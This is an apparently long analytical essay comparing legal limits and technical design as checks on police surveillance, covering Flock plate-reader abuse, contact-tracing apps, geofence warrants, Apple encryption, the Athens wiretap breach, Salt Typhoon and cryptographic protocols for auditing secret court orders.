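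In the fall of 2026, Wyoming legislators considered a bill that would limit the storage of plate records to three minutes and ban cameras from capturing anything except the plate. Under such a rule, a detective who learns of a burglary the next morning couldn't look up which cars were nearby. Langley says that more than 90 percent of searches without a full plate number happen within a week of the recording. A seven-day limit would therefore preserve most of these searches, while a three-minute limit would end nearly all of them. Whether the shorter limit is worth that loss depends on how often such searches solve crimes that police could not solve otherwise. Flock claims to assist in a million cases a year, but that figure does not show how many would have gone unsolved without the searches.

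Deletion doesn't always happen on time. In Bangor, Maine, cameras made by Leonardo kept data for longer than the 21 days that state law allows, and the company's technicians could not fix the problem when they learned of it. Existing Flock customers keep their current retention periods despite the company's new default, and officers can preserve data as evidence for a case. The ACLU worries that the exception for evidence could lead to police preserving everything they search for.

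The Institute for Justice considers all of these measures too weak and wants police to get a warrant before each search. Its lawyer Robert Frommer argues that audits would at most catch some offenders "after the fact, when the damage has already been done". Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, objects that officers often need plate information quickly. Courts have not settled the matter. A federal judge ruled in Norfolk's favor, but in October 2026 another in Oklahoma became the first to hold that a Flock search had violated the Fourth Amendment, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026).

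### Is the architecture at fault?

Fradella argues that the main defect is the system's architecture, not just the officers who misuse it. None of them had to hack anything, because the network is designed to let authorized users search records from many jurisdictions without asking anyone for permission. Logs can help expose misuse only after it happens, and only if someone reads them.

Langley has defended the existing design. He said the Braselton chief "was going to do this, one way or another", and pointed out that investigators had used Flock's logs to examine the case. Ulevitch goes further and says that, without Flock, more than 40 officers who were punished would have escaped punishment.

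Some officers probably would have stalked their victims without Flock. Investigators allege that a Kansas detective also hid a video camera in his estranged wife's bedroom and put monitoring software on her computer. But the Braselton chief worked 15 miles from his ex-girlfriend's home and searched for her car over about 13 months. He could hardly have followed her in person for that long while running a police department. The dispatchers and sheriff's office secretary who are also on the Institute for Justice's list would have had even less opportunity to do so. Surden's theory predicts this kind of misuse when a tool makes following someone take almost no effort.

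The record also shows that logging alone does not deter misuse. Officers searched hundreds or even thousands of times, though they knew, or should have known, that the system recorded their names. A Texas officer allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. He and others presumably expected nobody to check the logs, and for months nobody did. Even the NSA, with far more compliance staff, learned of some insider misuse only through confessions.

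However, architecture can't explain the discoveries of 2026, because the cameras, search form and log were much the same in spring and summer. By summer, more departments, reporters and victims were examining the logs, partly with Flock's new software. This is good evidence that oversight determines how much misuse is discovered. Fradella's argument is about how much misuse occurs, and the evidence favors him on that, but without a reliable count nobody can say how much a different design would prevent.

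The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since a lockout is itself a change to the architecture. Fradella objects that the August changes still let an officer search without outside approval, because the officer enters the case code. A department can fix part of that without waiting for Flock. Milwaukee's police took away most officers' access after one of them allegedly tracked a woman he was dating. Vermont's old system of request forms made officers go through a second person before a search rather than after it.

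### Searches that the agency approves

Immigration searches are a different problem because the searchers' superiors usually want them. More than 140 agencies used the cameras of Dayton, Ohio, for immigration-related searches over several years, although city policy did not allow this. The police chief in nearby Kettering had promised its cameras would not be used this way, but the Institute for Justice lists 184 immigration-related searches there in January 2026 alone. Some of the out-of-state searches in San Francisco were also for immigration enforcement, which state law prohibits.

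Dayton had collected the data under a policy that excluded immigration enforcement, so these searches were surveillance abuse even if the officers running them were doing their jobs and following their own agencies' rules. Because Dayton could not discipline another city's officers, it could only stop sharing its data with them.

Logs also recorded these searches, and officers sometimes entered candid reasons for them. Police in Akron, Ohio, tracked an activist who had criticized them and entered "activist recording" as the reason. People who expect their superiors to approve have little reason to hide what they are doing, so it took outsiders to object. An audit by the Illinois secretary of state found that US Customs and Border Protection had accessed camera data in violation of state law, and advocacy groups obtained logs that showed searches related to immigration and protests.

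Flock's latest answer is a filter that lets a city share its cameras for searches about some offenses, such as car theft, while blocking others. The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that this depends on officers labeling their searches accurately. According to the ACLU, when Flock began blocking forbidden search terms in June 2025, officers found that they could type "investigation" or "hehehe" instead. Such a filter could make abuse harder to find. An officer has little reason to avoid entering "immigration" if the word doesn't affect the results, and an auditor can search for it later. But if the word blocks the search, an officer who wants the data has a reason to enter a false label, which an auditor looking for "immigration" would miss.

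Ending the sharing works no matter what officers type, but it also blocks searches for stolen cars and missing people. It also requires a city to know who has access. In 2025 Customs and Border Protection could search more than 80,000 Flock cameras during an undisclosed pilot program. At least one police department did not know that its cameras were included. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's data. Officials shut down the cameras and covered them.

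More than 130 cities in 20 states have ended their contracts with Flock, according to *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026). Some of them have kept plate readers. Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 after a public outcry and hired its competitor Axon, with new rules on how long to keep data and when to share it with federal authorities (Axios, *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026).

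## Comparisons of different designs: contact tracing, phone location and encryption

We can't test whether a different search form would have reduced stalking through Flock's network. The closest thing to such an experiment came with Covid-19. In 2020 and 2021, many governments built apps to warn people who had been near an infected person. The apps did this in different ways, and in several countries the police then asked for the data.

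### How an app traces a contact

Most of the apps used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in a phone, to notice which other phones came near. Singapore's TraceTogether was centralized:

1. When a user signed up, the health ministry's server stored the phone number and gave the phone a supply of temporary codes that only the ministry could decrypt.
2. Phones near each other exchanged codes, and each phone kept a log for 25 days.
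3. A user who tested positive sent the log to the ministry.
4. The ministry decrypted the codes, which gave it the phone numbers of the people the user had been near, and its staff called them.

Germany's official Corona-Warn-App was decentralized and ran on software from Apple and Google:

1. Each phone made a random key every day and computed from it a code that changed every 10 to 20 minutes.
2. Phones near each other exchanged codes and kept a log for 14 days.
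3. A user who tested positive could upload the phone's own daily keys, but not the codes it had received.
4. Every phone with the app downloaded the infected users' keys, recomputed their codes and looked for them in its own log. If it found a match, it warned its owner.

The ministry in Singapore could identify the person behind a code, but nobody could do this in Germany, where police who seized the server would have found a list of random numbers. They would have learned little more from a seized phone unless they also had a phone that had been near it.

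Check-in apps such as Luca record who was at a restaurant and when, which is much more useful to a detective than a log of Bluetooth contacts.

### What the police obtained

Singapore's ministers had promised to use TraceTogether data only to trace infections. In January 2021, when nearly 80 percent of residents had joined, a minister told Parliament that the police could demand the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code. The police had already done so in a murder case. After an outcry, Parliament passed a law in February that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism. The law came after the abuse and still permitted part of what the government had promised not to do.

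Australia's federal government legislated much earlier. Its COVIDSafe app was based on Singapore's design, but within weeks of the launch Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use the data for anything except contact tracing. The act overrode other laws, so even a warrant could not give investigators access to the data. In November 2020, the inspector-general who oversees Australia's spy agencies reported that the agencies had collected some COVIDSafe data incidentally, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. The law seems to have worked, but it was not tested much, because COVIDSafe found only 17 contacts that human tracers had missed and fewer than a thousand infected users uploaded their logs.

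The state of Western Australia made a similar promise about its check-in app, SafeWA, but passed no statute. Police there obtained orders from justices of the peace, and the health department complied with three of them. One concerned the shooting of a motorcycle gang leader at a crowded racetrack in December 2020. The state's premier asked the police to stop. They declined, since the orders were lawful, and in June 2021 the state parliament banned the practice. (Victoria's health department refused three police requests for check-in data, so an institution could also hold out without a statute.)

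The closest comparison is within Germany, where the Corona-Warn-App added its own check-in function in April 2021. If the guests at the restaurant in Mainz had all used it instead of Luca, the police and the health office would have been the same, but the record of each visit would have stayed on the guest's phone. A simulated infection would have sent the guests a warning without giving the health office their names. Germany never passed a special statute for the Corona-Warn-App, although opposition parties asked for one, so its users had less specific legal protection than Luca's.

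The table adds Switzerland's SwissCovid, which combined the decentralized design with a purpose limit in the country's epidemics law.

| | Central system can identify people | Contacts stay on users' phones |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak or no specific law** | TraceTogether until February 2021: police used it in a murder case. SafeWA until June 2021: data released under three police orders | Corona-Warn-App: no known police use |
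| **Strong specific law** | Luca: police contacted 21 guests. COVIDSafe: incidental collection, no known use | SwissCovid: no known police use |

Law made some difference for the apps in the left-hand column, but not reliably. Police had nothing useful to request from the decentralized apps in the right-hand column, whatever the law. This supports the engineering view, but the comparison covers only six apps, and the worst results come partly from check-in lists, which are more useful to police than Bluetooth logs under any design. An absence of known cases is normally weak evidence, because abuse can go undetected. It is stronger evidence for the decentralized apps, because anyone who could read their published code could see that the server held no contact list.

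### Who chose the design, and what it cost

Apple limited health ministries' choice between centralized and decentralized apps. It restricted what ordinary apps could do with Bluetooth while a phone was locked, and lifted the restriction only for apps that used its decentralized system. Britain tried a centralized app on the Isle of Wight anyway, found that it detected only about 4 percent of nearby iPhones, and abandoned it in June 2020. France kept its centralized design, but Germany switched from a planned centralized app to a decentralized one in April 2020, after hundreds of researchers warned that governments could repurpose a centralized app for surveillance.

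Two American companies had in effect decided what European health officials could know, the kind of rule-making by design that worried Tien. The officials could not see who had infected whom or call contacts who ignored a warning. The apps still worked, and researchers estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that the decentralized app for England and Wales had prevented between 280,000 and 600,000 infections by the end of 2020. The loss to the police is harder to estimate. In Mainz, they would have lost 21 potential witnesses to a fatal fall, though they might have found them by asking the restaurant's staff or appealing to the public.

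### Geofence warrants

The same choice between storing data on a server and storing it on a phone arose with Google's Location History, which recorded where users had been. In a geofence warrant, police name a place and a time instead of a suspect, and the company identifies the people who were there.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) began with such a warrant. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and cameras had seen him apparently talking on a cell phone, and the police had no other lead. Under the warrant, Google would first supply anonymous data on every phone within 150 meters of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. Officers would then choose a shorter list, and Google would show where those phones had gone over two hours, inside or outside the 150-meter radius. Finally, Google would name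 the users who still interested the officers. The list shrank from 19 accounts to nine to three, one of which belonged to Okello Chatrie.

To find those 19, Google had to search every account that had the service switched on, about 592 million in late 2018, according to Resch in *Beyond Geofence Warrants*. Resch also describes how Arizona police jailed a warehouse worker, Jorge Molina, for six days on suspicion of murder because location data placed his Google account near the shooting. The likelier suspect, his mother's former boyfriend, had been carrying an old phone of Molina's that was still logged in.

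Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and 11,554 in 2020, with most of the increase coming in the first year. Federal agencies accounted for only 4 percent of them, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by beSpacific. The public has these figures because Google released them. California requires its police to report such warrants to a state database, but The Markup's *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing* (2021) found huge gaps between the database and Google's count of 3,655 requests from the state in three years.

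Most of these warrants were for ordinary crimes and had been signed by a judge or magistrate, so few would count as abuse by the officers. But they repurposed location data on a large scale, and some were very broad. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court about a warrant for 489 acres of Albuquerque that would have covered more than 3,000 users, over a thousand of them at a funeral service at an Islamic center. It would not have covered the main suspect, who had never turned on Location History. Another warrant covered nearly all of Aspen, Colorado, and 20 square miles around Vail.

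Google fought both, and neither produced any data. From 2022 it objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants, and in over 2,500 cases the police never replied to its letter. Their silence casts doubt on the quality of the original judicial review, because police who badly needed the data and thought the warrant was sound would presumably have answered.

### Moving the diary onto the phone

In December 2023 Google announced that it would store Location History on users' own phones. It also cut the default retention period from 18 months to three, and said it would encrypt any backups so that Google could not read them. By July 2025 it had moved or deleted all the Location History on its servers, so it can no longer use this data to answer geofence warrants.

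No court or legislature had required the change. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Location Data Move Will Reshape Geofence Warrant Use* (2023) expected it to reshape police work well before the appeals courts could rule. But according to Resch, two of those courts ruled in the summer of 2024, about a year before Google finished, and reached opposite conclusions. Google's reasons are unclear. According to Police Magazine, an employee told Forbes that the company wanted to end the warrants. Welty, in *Recent Developments Concerning Geofence Warrants*, says that only Google knows, but that it may have wanted to protect its users or just to be rid of the work of answering the warrants.

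The police could turn to phone companies instead. A "tower dump" lists every phone that connected to a cell tower during a given period. This is less precise than Google's data, which could place a phone to within about 20 meters. A tower's sector covers between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, so a dump can include many more bystanders. Resch argues that demand "migrated" to tower dumps, to location data that agencies buy from advertising companies and to other reverse searches. The companies' counts only partly support this.

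| Company and request | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Google, geofence warrants | 2020 | 11,554 |
| Google, geofence warrants | Since July 2025 | Cannot answer new ones |
| Verizon, tower dumps | First half of 2017 | About 8,870 |
| Verizon, tower dumps | First half of 2025 | 6,426 |
| AT&T, tower searches | Second half of 2025 | 7,613 demands, 29,997 searches |
| T-Mobile, tower dumps | 2025 | 16,793 |
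| T-Mobile, area dumps | 2025 | 54,198 |

Tower dumps at Verizon were 28 percent less common in early 2025 than eight years earlier, based on Verizon's *United States Transparency Report* and The Hill's *Verizon reports spike in government requests for cell 'tower dumps'* (2017). This is evidence against a big shift, though the period ends just as Google was finishing its move. AT&T's *Transparency Report* covers the months right after that, when the average search included an hour and 18 minutes of a tower's traffic, but half a year of data can't show a trend.

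T-Mobile's *Transparency Report for 2025* (2026) defines an area dump as a request for the subscribers who were near a particular area at a particular time, which is a geofence search under another name. T-Mobile processed almost five times as many area dumps in 2025 as Google received geofence warrants in 2020, though one warrant can count under more than one of T-Mobile's headings. T-Mobile's *2023 Transparency Report* (2024) did not mention area dumps among its examples of historical location data. Requests may have moved from Google to the phone companies, or an old practice may have been given a new label. Without a count from before 2024, there is no way to tell which happened.

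A phone company can't fully copy Google's solution. Google didn't need to know where its users had been, because the location diary was for their own use. But a phone network can't connect a call without identifying which tower the phone is using. Phone companies could delete the tower records sooner, but American carriers have chosen to keep them.

How much investigators lost is equally uncertain, because no agency has published how many crimes it solved with geofence warrants that it could not have solved otherwise. *Chatrie* may well have been one, since the detectives had no suspect until Google supplied three names.

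### A ruling on a database that no longer exists

When the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* in June 2026, Google had been unable to run such a search for almost a year. The vote was 6 to 3, as Macdonald reports in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (2026). The government had cited older cases about bank records and dialed numbers to argue that Chatrie gave up his privacy when he let Google record his movements. The majority replied that users do not really share such a record in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see it. It also noted that Location History recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the phone-company records the Court had protected in 2018.

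Kerr had urged a narrower result, although his theory of equilibrium adjustment would seem to favor tighter rules for such a powerful tool. He argued that the 2018 ruling did not apply, because Chatrie had opted in, and that police could draft a lawful geofence warrant in any case.

According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the federal appeals court must now decide whether the warrant was valid, but Chatrie may gain nothing even if he wins there. Under the good-faith exception, courts admit evidence from a defective warrant if officers reasonably relied on it, and no federal appeals court had excluded geofence evidence before the Supreme Court's ruling.

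Still, Google's engineers emptied only one database, while the Court's reasoning extends to location records that other companies hold. Some judges had already ruled along similar lines. In February 2025 a federal magistrate in Mississippi refused four applications for tower dumps around nine crime scenes, holding that police had no grounds to search everyone nearby. Two months later a court in Nevada found a tower dump unconstitutional but let prosecutors use the results. *Chatrie* did not settle whether an agency needs a warrant for data it buys.

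The legal change covers more than the design change did, but it has gaps that the design change did not have within its narrow range. The order of events also matters for Kerr's theory. The balance shifted back toward privacy before the Supreme Court acted, because a company decided it no longer wanted to hold the data.

### Locked phones and readable backups

Apple made a similar decision about the contents of iPhones in 2014. Until then, police with a warrant could send Apple a locked phone, and its staff would extract much of the data. The new software encrypted most data with a key that depended on the owner's passcode and a secret built into that phone's chip. Apple had neither the passcode nor a copy of the secret, so it could no longer extract that data.

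Prosecutors complained at once. The Manhattan district attorney said that in about the first year, his office could not search 111 iPhones for which it had warrants. The FBI told Congress that it could not open nearly 7,800 devices in 2017 because of encryption, but admitted the next year that it had counted many of them more than once. The *Washington Post* put the real number between 1,000 and 2,000.

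Police got around phone encryption in two ways. Some bought tools that exploit flaws in the phone's software. The research group Upturn found in 2020 that at least 2,000 American agencies had done this, so a design can become less effective without any change in the law. Police also asked Apple for backups. iPhones routinely copy their contents to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and Apple kept the keys to those copies. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had planned to give up the keys but dropped the plan after the FBI objected.

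In December 2022 Apple introduced an option called Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys to backups, photos and notes on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read them even when served with a warrant. Users have to turn it on, and most people leave default settings alone, as FBI agents did with their search form. Most backups therefore probably stayed readable by Apple.

### The British order

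Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British home secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", which obliges it to keep the ability to help with investigations. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and investigators still need separate authority to read anyone's data. The notice controls the design, so it tests directly whether law can undo one. (American phone companies have had to build in wiretapping since the 1990s, but that law does not oblige Apple to hold the keys to a backup.)

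The *Washington Post* reported on February 7, 2025 that Apple had received such a notice the month before. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that a later court filing showed the notice applied to iCloud users worldwide. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain within weeks and told existing users they would have a period of time to turn it off. Apple could not turn it off for them because it did not have their keys.

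Apple says it withdrew the feature instead of weakening it because an opening for one government would make every user less secure, according to Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data*. The government sees no difference between a backup and a suspect's house, which a judge can allow officers to enter. In its view, the notice only requires Apple to maintain an ability it had used to help the police for years.

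American politicians did more than any court to limit the order in its first year. President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September that applied only to British users.

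Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance powers, set out what followed. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a "change of circumstances" that the judges did not describe, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The government wanted even the existence of a notice kept secret. Two members of Congress complained to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

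On November 19 the judges rejected the secrecy and said the government had given Apple an encryption notice, according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. They have not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

For now, the law has undone the design in one country. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of November 21. British users lost it without being accused of anything, while a foreign suspect can still use it. How much British investigators gained is unknown. They can read the backups of people who would otherwise have turned the feature on, but no one has published how many such people there are. Data that existing users had already encrypted stays unreadable until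 they turn the feature off themselves. The terms of the notice are still secret, so Apple's customers cannot check whether it applies outside Britain.

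## Engineering studies of breached wiretap systems and auditable prototypes

Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required American phone companies to build their networks so that they can tap a customer's calls when a court orders it. This duty is much like the one in Britain's order to Apple. Engineers who oppose such laws argue that intruders can use the same taps. Some have studied networks where this happened, and others have designed systems that would make lawful wiretapping easier to check.

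### Why Congress required built-in taps

In the 1980s phone companies began to connect calls with digital switches, which are computers, and attaching a recorder to a customer's wires became an unreliable way to wiretap. If a suspect forwarded calls to another number, the switch diverted them before they reached those wires. The FBI persuaded Congress that the new switches threatened wiretapping in general. *Communications Surveillance*, a 2009 article that opposes built-in taps, accepts that wiretapping suited crimes such as bootlegging, which have no victim to complain to the police. CALEA, the law that followed, gave the police no new right to listen, since they still need a court order or other legal authority. From the police's point of view, it only kept new equipment from making those orders useless.

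*Accountable Wiretapping*, by Bates, Butler and colleagues, describes how a CALEA tap works. A phone company technician sets it up, and the switch then copies the target's calls to a collection point inside the company, which passes them to the police. Because the company's staff do this, the company can challenge an order it believes to be illegal. Carnivore, a tool the FBI had developed by 2000 to tap internet traffic, removed that check. Agents controlled it remotely from FBI offices and all used the same login, so nobody could tell afterwards which agent had done what.

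Police databases usually log every search, but wiretap systems keep few records. This is partly deliberate, because a corrupt technician with a full list of taps could warn every target. But the lack of records also makes it hard for an auditor to find an unauthorized tap.

### The Athens affair

CALEA applies only to switches in the United States. But manufacturers prefer to sell the same software everywhere, so the law had effects worldwide, according to *Communications Surveillance*. In January 2003 the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson sent Vodafone Greece, the country's largest cell phone company, an upgrade that included wiretapping code. Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping option, so the code was supposed to stay switched off.

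In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, somebody secretly installed software on Vodafone's switches that used their built-in wiretapping code to send copies of calls to other cell phones. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, reconstructed the breach from parliamentary testimony and technical records. The intruders tapped about 100 people, including Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defense, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, journalists, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy.

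Nobody noticed until January 2005, when the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault, and Ericsson's engineers found the tapped numbers in routine copies of the switches' memory, evidence that the two companies had held for months without looking at it.

Ericsson's full wiretapping product combines code in the switch that copies calls with a management program in which staff enter each court order. Both keep a list, so an auditor can compare the two lists and look for taps without an order. Vodafone had only the code in the switch. It also lacked several other safeguards and lost more of the evidence after the discovery.

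| Safeguard | What happened in Athens |
|---|---|
| Separate list of authorized taps | Vodafone had not bought the program that keeps it |
| Logs of commands given to the switch | Vodafone kept them for only five days, to save space for billing data |
| Logs of who had connected to the control system | An upgrade in July 2005 erased them on two of three servers, and Vodafone had kept no backups |
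| Visitor books | Vodafone destroyed those for one site under its normal six-month rule, during the investigation |
| Tracing the listeners' phones | Vodafone disabled the software within three days of learning about it, which almost certainly warned the intruders |
| Report to the independent privacy regulator | Vodafone went to the prime minister's office instead |

The management program might not have exposed the taps. The intruders' software kept the tapped numbers out of the switch's official list and hid itself from technicians, and people that skilled might also have fooled an audit program. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest monitoring the switch from a separate computer, which an intruder on the switch could not alter.

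In December 2006 the regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis worried that blaming phone companies encourages them to hide break-ins, and preferred regular outside inspections like those in aviation. When they wrote in 2007, investigators had not established who was responsible for the break-in. The suspects were Vodafone employees, a Greek contractor that wrote software for Ericsson, and American intelligence agencies, so the case could have been insider misuse, institutional abuse or foreign spying.

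The law offered little protection at the time. The code had been in the switches for two years when a Greek decree on procedures for lawful wiretaps took effect on March 10, 2005, the same day that Vodafone told the government about the illegal ones.

### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 American investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to China, had broken into U.S. phone networks. The group breached at least nine companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them then-presidential candidate Donald Trump. According to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024), the hackers took records of who called whom, mostly in the Washington area. They also listened to the calls and read the texts of a limited number of people.

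Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the Salt Typhoon hackers also breached several companies' built-in wiretap systems, called "lawful intercept" systems, which hold wiretap requests from the police. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of those requests to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

This does not prove that CALEA let the hackers in. *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) quotes officials who describe the wiretap systems as something the hackers reached during a campaign against dozens of phone companies. The networks also had plenty of other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, that found "major structural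 vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. One was SS7, an old protocol. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers had used SS7 for early reconnaissance but not to break in.

CISA kept that report from the public for four years. Senator Wyden, whose office learned of its findings in 2023, argues that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards before the attack. Congress might not have acted that fast, but keeping the report secret made it harder to press for those standards.

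In February 2026, FBI official Michael Machtinger said that Salt Typhoon was still a broad threat (CyberScoop, 2026). *Stranger Pings* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), a bipartisan House report from August, found that three Chinese state-owned phone companies still had extensive operations in the United States after regulators had denied or revoked their licenses. One company's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That is a reason to investigate the company, but it does not show that it helped the hackers.

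### Can built-in access be safe?

One answer to Salt Typhoon is to keep the taps and require companies to guard them better. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, ruled that CALEA itself obliges them to protect sensitive phone data from intruders. EPIC (2025) and two other groups met the commission that July to support the ruling. Phone companies did need better security. A government guide issued after the attack advised them to log activity on their networks and change default passwords, nearly twenty years after Vodafone's missing logs hampered the Greek investigation.

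Many engineers doubt that guarding wiretap systems better is enough. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, decided not to consider wiretapping requirements in its work because they add complexity. More complex software is harder to check for flaws, and Vodafone's switches already ran about 1,760 blocks of code.

The Athens case also shows why the two sides find it hard to compromise. In 2004, cell phones encrypted calls only as far as the nearest antenna. The calls then crossed the phone company's network unencrypted, and the intruders copied them there. Encrypting calls from one phone to the other would have kept the intruders from understanding the prime minister's calls, but it would also have made lawful wiretaps very difficult, because those copy calls at the same place.

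But abolishing built-in taps would not have protected most of Salt Typhoon's victims, because the hackers took their call records, which phone companies keep for billing and planning whether or not the police want them. Encrypting the calls would not have hidden those records either. The engineers' argument is much stronger for the few people whose conversations the hackers heard.

### Making lawful taps easier to check

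A well-guarded system can't stop an official who lies to the phone company. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) cites this case as one reason to build systems that let outsiders check surveillance without revealing whom it targets.

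Bates and colleagues proposed adding a log to existing CALEA systems. A device at the phone company would encrypt a copy of each tap's records and send it to an outside store, which could not read the records or even count the taps. A court could later compare the number of taps with the number of orders to detect any tap without an order. They estimated that three ordinary PCs could handle every CALEA tap in the country. Their prototype covered only taps on metadata, which by their count made up about 98 percent of all taps. The system would not have stopped the Athens intruders, because anyone who controls the switch can change what it sends to the log.

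Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh went further in 2014 and designed a system that would keep investigators from reading a record without an order. Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution* explains the main steps:

1. An investigator asks a court for access to a particular record, such as one customer's calls.
2. If the court agrees, it issues an order and publishes a sealed version, which does not reveal whose record it covers.
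3. The investigator can now read that record, but no record without its own published order.
4. If somebody later challenges the order, the court can unseal it, and everyone can see which record it covered.

The phone company does not have to learn which record the investigator read. Keeping this from the company prevents an employee from warning the suspect, but also prevents the company from objecting. Google could fight thousands of geofence warrants only because it knew what data investigators wanted.

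*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) presents protocols for finding people the police cannot yet name. Suppose a gang robs several banks and the police want to know which phones were near more than one of them. With an ordinary tower dump, they receive a list of everyone near each bank. The protocols compare the lists in encrypted form and reveal only the matches. Segal and colleagues tested the protocols in experiments and describe them as practical.

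### Proving facts about secret orders

Frankle and colleagues wanted the public to be able to check the orders that judges issue for emails and other stored data. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often seal these orders temporarily so that suspects don't find out, then forget to unseal them. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate, had proposed a public cover sheet for each order, listing details such as the type of crime and the date the seal expires. Frankle and colleagues designed a system that uses cryptography in place of the paper sheet.

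Their system starts from a "commitment", a number that fixes the contents of a document without revealing them. To make one, a judge's computer calculates

c = H(m, r)

where m is the order, r is a long random number and H is SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number. The judge publishes c and keeps m and r secret. Nobody can work backward from c to the order, and the judge cannot later produce a different order that gives the same c. The random number matters because without it, a suspect could run guesses about the order through H until one of them matched.

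The system also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency can prove, for example, that the email address in its request is the one a judge approved, without showing the address. The whole process works as follows:

1. The judge approves an order and posts its commitment on a public ledger, along with the date the seal expires. Nobody can change or delete entries on the ledger.
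2. The agency sends its request to the company. It also posts a commitment to the request and a proof that the request matches the judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment before it hands over the data. It then posts a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court for the order and check it against the original commitment.

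A forged signature would fail at the third step, as long as the company runs the check. If linking a request to one order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that the request matches one of the last 1,000 orders.

Courts could also publish national totals without any judge revealing an individual figure. Each judge would split their figure into random-looking shares and send one share to each of several courts. The table shows a simplified version with two judges and three courts, which keeps only the last two digits of each sum.

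| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, with 7 orders | 52 | 81 | 74 | 207 | 07 |
| Judge B, with 12 orders | 33 | 90 | 89 | 212 | 12 |
| Total at each court | 85 | 171 | 163 | 419 | 19 |

Each court sees only its own column, from which it can learn nothing about either judge. When the courts add up their totals, they get 19, the correct number of orders. The real design uses the 12 regional federal appeals courts, and the individual figures stay secret as long as at least one court keeps its shares private.

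### What the system costs

The computing costs are low compared with the hours or days that officials often spend on a surveillance request.

| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Create a proof about an order | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Store a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments |
| Check that a request matches one known order | A few milliseconds |
| Check that it matches one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
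| Add up figures from 1,000 judges | Less than 20 seconds |

Counting how many judges issued more than ten orders took longer, tens of minutes in the larger tests, which is still acceptable for a report that comes out once or twice a year. Frankle and colleagues ran all the simulated judges on one computer with invented data, so their times leave out real network delays. Somebody must also set up the proof system honestly, because anyone who kept the secret numbers used in the setup could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions do the setup together, so that one honest participant is enough.

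### Why courts still use paper

Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle, yet no court is known to use any of these systems. American courts have not even solved the simpler problem of showing that an order is genuine. Ukani, Greer and colleagues describe in *WarrInt* how Verizon received a forged search warrant in 2023 and gave a woman's address to her stalker. Online sellers have offered to impersonate the police for $100 to $250.

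An ordinary digital signature doesn't solve this, because it fails if anyone changes the document after signing. Court clerks routinely add case numbers and stamps after the judge has signed, and staff print and scan the pages. Federal agents have filed screenshots of orders that also showed their open browser tabs. The company usually can't verify an order by phoning the court, because clerks aren't allowed to discuss sealed orders.

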